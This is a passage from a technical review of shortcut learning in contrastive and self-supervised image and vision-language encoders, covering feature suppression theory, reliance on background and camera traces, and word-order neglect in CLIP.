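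Here y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and s is +1 for a fluffy animal and −1 for any other. The third term is the background. Each image has one background feature k, drawn at random from K − 2 possible ones, and ρ is its value, for instance +1 for grass and −1 for forest. The vectors v are orthogonal directions, and each φ is the strength of a feature, meaning how far it moves the image along its direction. An augmentation replaces only the noise.

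The encoder f is linear: it multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each output. Its loss is the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse:

L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

The first term falls as the embeddings of an image's two copies become more similar. The second rises when randomly drawn images have embeddings that point in similar or opposite directions. An encoder with p outputs reaches the minimum, −p, if each output is the same for both copies and has a mean square of 1, and if the product of any two different outputs averages 0. Fluffiness, the class, the background or a constant can each provide such an output.

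Suppose there are three outputs and one background feature, with strengths of 0.8 for the class, 1 for fluffiness and 0.9 for the background. The class feature takes the values ±0.8, so the encoder needs a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, to turn it into an output of ±1. The weight is only 1.11 for the background, and 1 each for fluffiness and the constant. Ignoring noise, the squared weights of an encoder that uses the constant, fluffiness and the background add up to 3.23. Using the class instead of the background would give the same loss but raise the sum to 3.56. The loss-minimising encoder with the smallest weights therefore leaves out the class and cannot tell dogs from cats.

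In the general theorem, the smallest-weight encoder with p outputs (p ≤ K) keeps the p largest entries among 1, φ₁², φ₂² and, for each background feature, φₖ²/(K − 2). The 1 stands for the constant, and the background entries are divided by K − 2 because each background feature occurs in only one image out of K − 2. If the class is not among the entries kept, it disappears from the embedding completely, although other encoders with the same loss retain it. With 48 possible background features instead of one, a background feature would need a strength of more than 5.5 to displace a class of strength 0.8.

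Xue and colleagues checked this by training linear encoders with gradient descent. The encoders stopped representing the class when the variance of the background feature rose above 0.64, the variance of the class feature. When the two variances were equal, some runs kept the class and others did not.

In this setting a larger embedding solves the problem, because four outputs would leave room for the class as well. Tests on RandBit partly support this. On handwritten digits, larger embeddings helped when there were few added bits but did not prevent suppression when there were 15. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, accuracy with one added bit rose from 11.7 to 38.5 per cent when Xue and colleagues made the network 32 times as wide. Widening the network increases its overall capacity as well as the size of the embedding, so some of this gain may not come from reduced suppression.

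A second theorem assumes that there are so many possible backgrounds that each image has its own, and that augmentations disturb the class feature slightly but leave the background intact. The smallest-weight encoder then drops the class feature however many outputs it has, because any weight on that feature would make the two copies of an image differ, while the background identifies the image perfectly. According to Xue and colleagues, an augmentation that disrupts the background helps in this case.

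All these theorems concern the encoder with the smallest weights. Whether gradient descent finds that encoder is still a conjecture, and researchers have not agreed whether it favours small weights or low rank (few independent dimensions) in problems of this type. In deep networks, a feature's variance may also be a poor guide to how easy it is to learn. Wu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on points from two classes that differ in two coordinates, with 16 more coordinates of noise. Both informative coordinates vary much more than any noise coordinate, and the embedding had ten dimensions, so the linear theory predicts that the encoder would keep them. But after SimCLR training, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right only 58 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. With Wu and colleagues' own loss, it reached 85.3 per cent. This was a single run, so it is only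 weak evidence against a simple ranking by variance.

### Features that an encoder learns and then loses

Xue and colleagues apply the same reasoning to supervised contrastive learning, in which any two images with the same label can form a positive pair. If the labels are only "dog" and "cat", fluffiness does not help lower the loss. Every encoder that minimises the loss gives all the training images of a class the same embedding. When this also happens on new images, it is called class collapse, and fluffy dogs can no longer be distinguished from other dogs.

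An encoder that collapses on its training images does not have to collapse on new ones. If images have far more dimensions than there are training examples, an encoder can respond to fluffiness and use each training image's particular noise to cancel that response. New images have different noise, so the cancellation fails and fluffiness shows up in their embeddings. An encoder with the smallest possible weights does not do this, and Xue and colleagues proved that it collapses on new images too.

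They also proved that gradient descent can learn the subclass early in training if the subclass feature has a large enough average value. Then they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 with labels for only 20 broad groups. Probe accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell, while accuracy on the broad groups did not drop. Some of the finer classes, such as rockets and roads, reached high accuracy before the encoder lost them. So, at least in supervised contrastive training, a feature may be missing because continued optimisation removed it, rather than because it was too hard to learn.

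### Methods without negatives

Several popular methods train on pairs of views without negatives. In BYOL, one network learns to predict the embedding that a slowly changing copy of itself produces for the other view. Such methods might seem to avoid the problem, because the encoder no longer learns just enough to tell the positive from negatives and then stops.

Chen and colleagues mention that BYOL also suffered from feature suppression in a preliminary test on RandBit, but they give no figures. They expected the same of methods that cluster images, since random bits would make perfect clusters.

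Theory now gives a better reason to doubt that removing negatives helps. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) analyses an objective that makes two views agree while keeping the outputs uncorrelated and equally variable. It proves that an optimal encoder with r outputs keeps the r features that are most stable across views. For a feature with two equally common values, stability is the correlation between the views. If the background is the same in 99 per cent of pairs and the visible object in 95 per cent, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.90, so the background takes priority.

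In this result, an encoder can lose a feature just because cropping disturbs it more than others, however simple the feature is. All outputs have the same variance, so a strong feature has no advantage over a weak one. The encoder is then useful for a later task to the extent that the features it kept predict the task's labels. Luthra and colleagues confirmed the predicted relationships on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, using encoders trained with four methods that don't use negatives. Some attributes could be recovered almost fully from a moderate number of features, but the average over all 40 was lower. They also extended the analysis to simplified versions of BYOL and of JEPA, a family of methods that predict the embedding of one part of an input from another.

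Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, note that JEPA methods confuse slowly varying noise with the movement they are meant to capture. *Predictive Closure* (2026) qualifies the idea that a JEPA encoder drops whatever is hard to predict. The colour of a traffic light may be hard to predict, but it helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off, so an encoder that represents the cyclist can benefit from representing the light. Features are kept or dropped as sets, and a set of features that predict one another well can still be dropped if it needs more room than the embedding has.

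Direct comparisons on real data do not resolve this question. Wu and colleagues used six methods to train encoders on images of blood cells, trained them further with labels, and tested whether they could recognise one type of leukaemia. SimCLR led to the right diagnosis for 16 of 24 patients, as did BYOL and two other methods without negatives. Another method without negatives led to 17. There were too few patients to rank the methods, and nobody had established that the images contained a shortcut.

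### How artificial the evidence is

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic. RandBit is the most extreme because, unlike any real background, its clean binary code appears at every pixel and escapes all augmentation. DigitOnImageNet repeats its digit nine times, and for Trifeature, Robinson and colleagues had removed the augmentations that normally discourage the use of colour. These experiments show that an easy feature can displace a harder one, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary photographs, where features are correlated and augmentations disturb most of them to some extent.

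*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) found the same effect in real recordings. After an encoder that matches sounds with text was trained on a large amount of additional speech, much of it single words, its accuracy rose from 13.3 to 89.4 per cent at recognising spoken keywords but fell from 34.8 to 21.1 per cent at recognising emotions in speech. Lack of room in the embedding was not the cause. After brief further training on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different emotional tones, emotion recognition reached 50.8 per cent, while keyword recognition fell only to 84.5. Using all 2,048 numbers of the embedding instead of the usual 1,024 closed just 18 per cent of the gap that the added speech had opened. This gives little support to the idea that size was the limit, although training a larger embedding would be a different test.

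More data may sometimes help a model learn harder features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats supervised learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the errors that remain. Suppose a complex rule takes 990 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits on each example. After 9,900 examples, the savings equal the extra 990 bits, and a learner that compresses optimally switches to the complex rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched rules in the predicted order.

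In contrastive training, a harder feature may barely reduce the loss on each example, because the shortcut may already identify nearly every positive. More examples of the same kind then do not make the harder feature worth learning. In the audio experiments, further training on 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left emotion recognition unchanged. The captions also described the scene, for example ducks near a man who is yelling, and the ducks were enough to match the clip to its caption.

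## Which context features do image encoders rely on?

In real photographs, context correlates with the subject, and nobody knows how many bits of information the context carries. Researchers therefore have to test trained encoders to find out which context features they use. A linear probe can show that an embedding contains a feature, such as the camera model. To test whether a feature also affects the encoder's predictions, researchers have to change it while keeping the target concept fixed, for example by pasting a bird onto a new background.

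### Colour

Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours because the same light falls on the whole scene and large surfaces such as sky or grass often appear in both. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SimCLR, illustrated this with histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity and ignore where the pixels are. The histograms were similar for crops of the same photograph but visibly different between photographs. The researchers conjectured that a network could match crops by colour alone.

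They then varied the strength of SimCLR's random recolouring. Raising it from one eighth of the default to the full default increased linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent. The accuracy of a supervised network trained with the same augmentations fell from 77.0 to 75.7 per cent. One would expect this if colour were a shortcut for matching crops, because a photograph's colours help distinguish it from thousands of others but are much less useful for deciding whether it shows a beagle. This evidence is indirect, since recolouring might also help in other ways. The experiment with rendered objects gives more direct evidence, because von Kügelgen and colleagues measured background hue in the embeddings and found that it disappeared when they added recolouring.

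Chen and colleagues also found a shortcut that comes from batch normalisation rather than from the photographs. Many networks use this step, which rescales a layer's outputs by their average and spread over a group of images. When training runs on many processors, each one usually computes these statistics for its own images, and the two copies of a photograph sit on the same processor. The network can then use the statistics to help identify the positive without improving its embeddings. SimCLR avoids this by computing the statistics over all processors together.

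How much an encoder responds to colour also depends on the training task. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO encoders with the same architecture on the same images. DINO learns by matching views of an image, without captions or negatives. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but DINO's embeddings responded more to colours and styles, and CLIP's more to object categories and text in the image. This difference in embeddings does not establish that colour leads DINO to wrong answers.

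### Backgrounds and neighbouring objects

If one crop of a safari photograph shows a giraffe and the other a zebra, contrastive training pulls the two animals' embeddings together. A crop may also contain both the zebra and the grassland around it, and recolouring leaves the shapes in the background intact. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, call the first problem contextual bias and the second background bias. They trained MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, on everyday scenes with several objects and tested it with a linear probe on pictures of flowers. The probe's accuracy often fell as the encoder trained for longer, which they attribute to the mixing of different objects.

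They also found evidence that such encoders do attend to objects. They computed which regions of an image contributed most to telling it apart from other images, and compared these regions with outlines of the objects. On photographs of birds, the overlap was 0.46 (1 would be a perfect match), about the same as a supervised classifier's 0.45. The encoders' overlap was higher than the classifier's on flowers and lower on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. However, the method discards negative contributions, and without this step the overlap on birds was only 0.29.

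ImageNet-9 also has versions for testing the effect of a changed background, in which each object appears on the background of another photograph. That photograph comes from the same class, a random class, or always the next class in a fixed order. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) reports this test for a supervised network, MoCo-v2, and two methods without negatives, BYOL and SwAV (which assigns views to clusters). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

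| Encoder | Original photograph | Background from same class | Background from random class | Background from next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| MoCo-v2 | 92.7 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| BYOL | 94.9 | 86.2 | 79.6 | 77.6 |
| SwAV | 94.1 | 82.2 | 71.3 | 69.0 |
| MoCo-v2, trained with background swaps | 94.2 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 82.2 |

The difference between the third and fourth columns is the best measure of background reliance here, because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy somewhat even when the background is of the right class. The difference is 11.1 points for MoCo-v2 and 10.9 for SwAV, compared with 7.3 for the supervised network and 6.6 for BYOL. Longer training reduced it slightly for MoCo-v2, to 10.0, but raised it to 9.1 for BYOL and 11.4 for SwAV.

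These encoders classified images poorly from the background alone. When the test images contained only background, with the gap left by the object filled in, MoCo-v2 classified 14.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. So an encoder may be unable to identify the class from the background and still make more mistakes when the background does not match the object.

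In the background swaps of the last row, Ryali and colleagues occasionally gave the anchor and the positive new random backgrounds, and occasionally added a context-matched negative, which has the same background as the anchor. An encoder that relies on the background will place this negative close to the anchor. Each anchor had at most one such negative, among more than 65,000 others. Its effect is less surprising given that InfoNCE at a low temperature mainly pushes away the nearest negatives. In a separate comparison on ordinary ImageNet photographs, random backgrounds raised linear-probe accuracy from 67.7 to 69.1 per cent, and adding the matched negative raised it to 69.7.

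Background swaps helped more when labels were scarce. After long training, they raised the accuracy of a linear probe by 1.2 points when it was trained on all of ImageNet's labels and by 4.0 points when it was trained on 1 per cent of them. A probe with many labelled examples can probably learn to give the background little weight, while a probe with few depends more on how the encoder has arranged the embeddings.

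Replacing backgrounds in training images barely changed the accuracy of supervised networks on ordinary photographs (76.6 per cent at best, against 76.4 without it). It also didn't help a network that learned by predicting how far an image had been rotated. Ryali and colleagues suspect that background changes help mainly when training compares images with one another, because only then can the network use backgrounds to place two images close together or far apart in its representation.

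Image encoders have become much larger since 2021, but they still recognise objects less well when the objects around them are unusual. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted how often 80 kinds of object appear together in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. A toaster, for example, often appears with a microwave and rarely with a car. The paper then compared how well models recognised an object among typical and atypical companions. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about 2 billion, so more data did not close the gap. A linear probe on DINOv3, a recent encoder trained without labels, had a gap of 8.6 points, but this was measured with a different score and is not directly comparable with the other two.

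Natural photographs with odd combinations may also be harder for other reasons, such as a small or partly hidden object. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated artificial scenes with every object fully visible. For the DINOv3 probe, the gap grew with the number of companions, reaching 37.2 points with four. The researchers also asked people to list what they saw in an early version of these scenes. People named the object 98.3 per cent of the time when the background was empty, and 97.3 per cent of the time when the scene included companions that never appear with the object in COCO. For a DINOv3 model further trained on COCO, the rate fell from 98.0 to 67.0 per cent.

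Part of this failure may come from the training on COCO rather than the original encoder, since a classifier trained on ordinary scenes can learn that toasters appear with microwaves. When Gairola and colleagues pasted extra objects into the scenes during this training, the average gap disappeared on generated scenes, but a gap of 4.1 points remained on real ones. Such changes to the training images had much less effect when the encoder was frozen, which suggests that its embeddings already mix objects with the things that usually appear near them. Further training cannot explain CLIP's failure, because CLIP classified the images by comparing them directly with text.

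*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tests CLIP-type encoders on 23,176 composite images of birds, in which the background changes while the bird, its position and its size stay fixed. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type, for example from land to water, lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. The paper also measures how much the model's preference for its original answer shifts. For the original CLIP, changing to the other type of background shifted this preference 1.67 times as much as changing to another background of the same type. Since a change within the same type had more than half the effect of a change between types, much of the effect has to do with the particular scene or the pasting rather than with land or water as such.

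### Scenes in video

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of swap with video. In their test videos, a person from one clip appears against the background of another, so the action and the scene suggest different labels. They gave CLIP the middle frame of each video and a list of 400 actions. Its answer matched the person's action in 4.32 per cent of cases and the action that belonged to the background in 15.07 per cent. SigLIP2, a newer encoder of the same type, gave similar results.

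The bias was greatest where the background was distinctive and nearly always appeared with one action. When the background came from videos of weather forecasts, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.09 per cent of the time and the person's real action only 3.64 per cent of the time. Backgrounds that suit many actions had much less influence.

About four in five answers matched neither the person nor the background, so the scene explains only some of the errors. A single frame also contains no movement, and many actions are hard to recognise without it. Unlike CLIP, which learned from captioned still images, an encoder trained to match clips from the same video is also rewarded for recognising the scene they share. The swap test could reveal this too, because an encoder that had used the pool to match diving clips would place a diver moved to a football field closer to football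 than to diving.

### Traces of the camera

Some context features are invisible to people. Camera lenses and sensors leave faint patterns in an image's pixels, as do sharpening, resizing and compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 encoders by processing ImageNet photographs in different ways and training linear probes to recognise the processing. Image-text encoders such as CLIP carried the strongest traces. With the best of them, a probe could identify which of six compression settings had been applied with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Some supervised networks came close, especially those with the ConvNeXt architecture. Encoders trained to match views of an image, such as DINO and MoCo v3, generally carried the weakest traces.

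Testing for the camera itself is harder because people photograph different things with different cameras. A probe might identify a wildlife photographer's camera from the birds in the pictures. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered 95 per cent of each image, leaving only the edges, and never put the same photographer's pictures in both the training and test sets. Probes on all the image-text encoders still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera more than 20 per cent of the time, and on some encoders more than 30 per cent. Random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

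A test of whether these traces affect decisions used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other among many candidates. In the first version of the test, all the candidates came from the other type of camera. In the second, the wrong candidates came from the same type as the given photograph, which makes each comparison a conflict triplet. All the encoders did worse in the second version, and image-text encoders lost the most. An encoder that nearly always ranked the right photograph first in the first version could do so less than 85 per cent of the time in the second.

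Compression can mislead encoders in the same way. Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably when the query shared its compression setting with only the right class or only the wrong classes. Accuracy barely fell when all the candidate neighbours had one setting and the query had another, because the mismatch then affects right and wrong candidates alike and hardly changes their ranking. Ordinary robustness tests, which degrade every test image in the same way, can therefore miss the problem.

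Image-text encoders carry the strongest traces of the camera and of processing. This is surprising because two crops of one photograph share a camera, so information about the camera should be more useful for matching crops than for matching a picture to its caption. Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to augmentation, since methods that match crops usually blur and recolour them heavily, while CLIP does not. When they trained a CLIP-type encoder with blurring, recolouring and random conversion to grey, the traces of processing became much weaker, and those of the camera also tended to weaken, but less consistently. Augmentation is not the whole explanation, because SigLIP also trains without heavy augmentation but encodes less about compression than other image-text encoders.

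Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders trained on labels or captions learn to represent the camera because cameras and their settings correlate with what people photograph. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this explanation, they assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one. As this share rose, supervised networks encoded compression more strongly and relied on it more. The networks also became better at encoding resizing and the make of the camera, although the experiment had not tied either to the classes. They apparently learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

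To train contrastive encoders, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from the web collection. The correlation between caption topic and camera settings was natural in one set, stronger in another and weaker in the third. Encoders trained with CLIP's loss on the strongly correlated set were the most easily misled by a change of camera and the worst at recognising objects. The linear probe results were less clear. An encoder can evidently come to rely more on the camera without a probe becoming correspondingly better at predicting the camera from the encoder's embeddings.

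Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add recolouring, blurring and conversion to grey during training. The second was to add a linear layer to an already trained encoder. They trained a classifier to predict the compression setting from the layer's output, then trained the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible while keeping its output close to the original embedding. They repeated these two steps ten times. The table gives results for a supervised network. Its middle columns show the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between cases where the compression or camera favours the right answer and cases where it favours the wrong ones.

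| Remedy | Effect of compression | Effect of camera type | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentation | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Both remedies reduce the camera's influence without using camera labels, but each lowers accuracy by about one point. On large released encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the added layer kept accuracy on objects the same or raised it slightly. It also often helped with unusual images such as sketches, mostly for the encoders that had been most sensitive to the camera, though it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

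The same traces can help with other tasks. Networks trained on data in which class correlated strongly with compression were better at telling generated images from photographs, a task where fine pixel patterns are close to what the network is meant to detect.

### Tissue outside the heart

In medical images, it is often unclear which parts count as context. Nakashima, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Contextual Bias in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Deep Learning*, studied heart scans of 1,742 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, each with one of four types of heart muscle disease. A network trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.806 for one trained on the heart alone and 0.784 for one trained on everything except the heart. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

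The tissue around the heart contains a lot of information about the diagnosis, but not all of it is necessarily a shortcut. One of the four diseases, amyloidosis, deposits misfolded proteins throughout the body, so signs of it outside the heart may be genuine. Other differences, such as body fat or bone density, may only reflect which patients tend to get which disease. A network trained on the background alone cannot separate these cases. Its score also doesn't show how much a network that sees the whole image relies on the background.

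Contrastive pretraining on the Cleveland scans improved diagnosis. Networks that saw whole images scored 0.833 without it, 0.875 with SimCLR, 0.835 with MoCo and 0.863 with BYOL. Nakashima and colleagues also adapted the pretrained networks to a public set of 150 scans from a hospital in Dijon, where the diagnoses partly differ from Cleveland's. These networks scored 0.978, 0.919 and 0.925, respectively, while a network first trained on the Cleveland diagnoses scored 0.850. The Dijon set is small and the uncertainty is large (plus or minus 0.133 for the 0.850), but all three contrastive methods scored higher than that network.

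It is less clear that pretraining made the networks rely more on the heart. Nakashima and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributed to the network's output, and measured what share of the total fell on the heart. On the Dijon scans, the share rose from 7.2 to about 9.5 per cent with all three methods. On the Cleveland scans, it fell from 11.5 per cent to between 8.7 and 10.2 per cent. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that amyloidosis explains the fall, and the share dropped sharply for patients with the disease. But it also dropped for patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from 7.1 to 4.2 per cent with SimCLR.

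The saliency maps may not be reliable enough to show which context features the networks rely on. Even for the network trained on the heart alone, only 16.2 per cent of the saliency on the Cleveland scans fell on the heart. Nakashima and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model they are meant to explain. A more direct test would give the pretrained networks one patient's heart with another patient's surroundings and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nakashima and colleagues used random backgrounds as a training method instead. This lowered the score on the Cleveland scans from 0.833 to 0.801, but raised the score on the Dijon scans from 0.850 to 0.884 for the network first trained on Cleveland data.

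### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. Any correlation between context and label is then about as strong in the test set as in the training set, so relying on context improves accuracy on both. In the compression experiment of Stojnić and colleagues, stronger correlations led to higher accuracy when they compressed the test images by the same rule as the training images. On the original test images, strong correlations lowered accuracy. If they had tested only on the compressed images, the network that relied most on compression would have seemed the best.

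The problem is especially serious when an encoder has to recognise individuals, a task for which engineers often use the triplet loss. Suppose a diver photographs 100 turtles on two dives each, taking ten pictures of a single turtle per dive. An encoder could learn to recognise the dive from the colour of the water and the look of the seabed, which barely change during a dive. If a random fifth of the pictures goes into the test set, practically every test picture has others from its own dive in the training set, so an encoder that recognises only the dive would find the right turtle almost every time. If the first dive with each turtle is instead used for training and the second for testing, the same encoder would be right about 1 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

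The choice of triplets also affects whether the encoder learns about the turtle or only the dive. When the label is the turtle's identity, 9 of the 19 possible positives for each anchor come from the anchor's own dive, and none of the negatives do. The dive encoder can have zero loss on triplets with those 9 positives. The other 10 come from the second dive, and they force the encoder to learn something about the turtle. If the diver had met each turtle only once, the turtle and the dive would be indistinguishable in the data, and no split of the pictures could show which one the encoder had learned.

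To test for a shortcut, the training and test data must differ in the context that might serve as one. If several cameras film people walking through a station, testing on a camera that was not used in training means the encoder can't rely on a familiar background. But people wear the same coat in front of every camera, so an encoder that recognises coats would still do well. Detecting that shortcut requires test recordings from another day, when people have changed their clothes.

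A lower score on a later day doesn't prove a shortcut either, because the turtles may have grown or the water may be murkier. The two-camera test of Ramos and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only the wrong candidates and keeping the query and the right answer fixed. If the diver met several turtles on each dive, one version of the test could take the wrong candidates from the query's dive, and a second version could take them from other dives. If the encoder does worse in the first version, and the wrong turtles are otherwise equally hard to tell from the right one, the encoder is using features of the dive to match images.

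## What do encoders of captions and text match instead of meaning?

Image-text models such as CLIP use one encoder for pictures and another for captions. InfoNCE trains them to match each picture to its own caption and each caption to its own picture.

An encoder can often match a picture to the right caption without representing the caption's full meaning. If only one picture in the batch shows a horse, the word "horse" is enough to identify its caption, and the encoder can ignore what the horse is doing.

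### Numbers added to pictures and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, adapted the random-bit experiments of Chen, Luo and Li to captions. They gave each picture a six-digit number, which they pasted along the picture's top edge in handwritten digits and typed at the end of its captions. The handwriting varied, so the encoder had to recognise the digits themselves. They added the numbers after augmentation, so cropping could not remove them.

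They used two collections with five captions per picture: Flickr30k, with 31,000 pictures, and MS-COCO, with 123,287. They fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They scored each model by measuring how often a correct match was among its top 1, 5 and 10 results, both when searching for captions and when searching for pictures, and adding up the six percentages, so a perfect score is 600. The scores in the table are for test data without numbers.

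| Model and training data | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no numbers | 543.5 | 447.5 |
| CLIP, with numbers | 436.2 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, no numbers | 409.0 | 363.8 |
| VSE++, with numbers | 3.4 | 0.7 |

When the test pictures and captions also carried numbers, both models trained with numbers scored perfectly. Without the numbers, CLIP scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, and VSE++ did no better than guessing, which would score about 3.2 on the 1,000 test pictures of Flickr30k and 0.6 on the 5,000 of MS-COCO.

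The numbers cover part of the picture and lengthen the caption, which might do harm by itself. To test this, Bleeker and colleagues added numbers to only the pictures or only the captions, so that they could not help with matching. CLIP then scored as well as it did without numbers. VSE++ scored slightly worse when only the captions had numbers, mainly on MS-COCO. So nearly all of the damage occurs when the numbers help to find the match.

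In another version, they drew a random number for each pair in a batch and varied how many values it could take. With more bits, scores rose on test data with numbers and fell on test data without them. With 0 bits, when every pair had the same number, CLIP's scores did not change. This fits the earlier calculation of saturation. A unique number for every picture carries about 15 bits in Flickr30k and 17 in MS-COCO, which is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

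The result for CLIP goes beyond the earlier experiments, in which encoders started from random weights and may never have learned the harder features. CLIP could already match pictures to captions by their content, and a few epochs of fine-tuning made it worse at this. Retrieval depends on distances, so the scores don't reveal whether the old features disappeared from the embeddings or only lost their influence. A linear probe could distinguish the two. (Two remedies that the researchers tried recovered only part of the loss.)

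### Several captions for one picture

Bleeker and colleagues also offer a theorem about pictures with several captions. Suppose one caption of a picture mentions some boats and a red car, and another mentions the boats and a car on a street. Both captions share the boats and the car, only the first (A) contains the colour, and only the second (B) contains the street. The information in the picture that matters for the captions is then:

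R = S + C_A + C_B

Here S is what the picture shares with both captions, C_A is what it shares only with caption A, and C_B is what it shares only with caption B. According to Theorem 1, InfoNCE produces "minimally sufficient" picture embeddings, which contain only what the picture shares with one caption and never contain all of R. The proof compares S + C_A with S + C_A + C_B, which is larger whenever caption B adds anything.

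The inequality is correct, but the proof assumes its most important step, that InfoNCE fits the embedding to one caption and discards the rest. During training, each picture appears with all of its captions in turn. An embedding that leaves out the street therefore does badly whenever the picture is paired with caption B.

A small example shows that the lowest loss can require both details. Suppose pictures show a red or blue car on a street or in a harbour, with all four combinations equally common, and each caption mentions either the colour or the place, equally often. An encoder could represent these with two numbers:

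- Pictures: (±1, ±1)/√2, where the first sign gives the colour and the second the place.
- Captions about colour: (1, 0) for red and (−1, 0) for blue.
- Captions about place: (0, 1) for the street and (0, −1) for the harbour.

Every picture then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both captions that fit it and −0.71 with the two that do not. With many negatives and a low temperature, the loss is 0.69 nats below that of guessing, the lowest possible here. If the picture encoder kept only the colour, the loss could be at most 0.35 nats below that of guessing. The InfoNCE loss is therefore lower when the encoder keeps both details, even though the picture's embedding never coincides with either caption's. The theorem does not hold for an encoder that minimises the average loss over all captions, though real encoders may still drop such details once easier features have saturated the loss.

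The experiment with numbers does not test the theorem, because all five captions of a picture carry the same number. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much caption-specific information the encoders keep, and suggest giving each caption its own number. Their results count against the theorem in one respect. A minimally sufficient embedding would keep everything a picture shares with its caption, but VSE++ learned almost nothing except the digits.

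### Captions without word order

The objects named in an ordinary caption may identify a picture nearly as well as a serial number would. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of the test captions in MS-COCO and Flickr30k. Most of the models they tested, including CLIP, still found the right matches almost as often as before. Matching also suffered little when they cut the pictures into strips or squares and shuffled the pieces. Few captions in these collections use the same words as another caption to describe a different scene, so the models rarely need word order to find the right match.

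They then built three tests that depend on word order. In the relations test, the model is given an image of a horse eating grass and has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attributes test, it has to choose between a crouched cat with an open door and an open cat with a crouched door. In the third test, it has to pick the original caption from five versions with the words in different orders. CLIP was right 63 per cent of the time on relations and 62 per cent on attributes, where guessing gives 50. BLIP, which combines a contrastive loss with other objectives, reached 88 per cent on attributes but only 56 per cent on relations expressed by verbs.

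Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that contrastive training causes this neglect of word order, because it uses the same matching task as the retrieval tests. Word order would help only if a batch also contained a caption with the same words arranged to mean something else, which web captions seldom provide. They did not train a model from scratch to test this, but they cite an experiment by Tejankar and colleagues (2021) in which training on unordered words instead of captions did not significantly hurt image classification.

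They fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with an extra negative for each caption, made by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives or phrases. This is a kind of context-matched negative, since the words alone can no longer identify the positive. They also added similar pictures to each batch. The table compares the resulting model, NegCLIP, with the original (accuracy in per cent).

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
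|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 71 |
| Word order, MS-COCO | 20 | 46 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 91 |

NegCLIP did about as well as CLIP on ordinary classification and retrieval. Its gains on tests with altered captions could partly come from learning what an altered caption looks like, since the word swaps used in training resemble the ones in the tests. A model can also reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" without using the image, because the caption is implausible.

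### Hard negatives and a new shortcut

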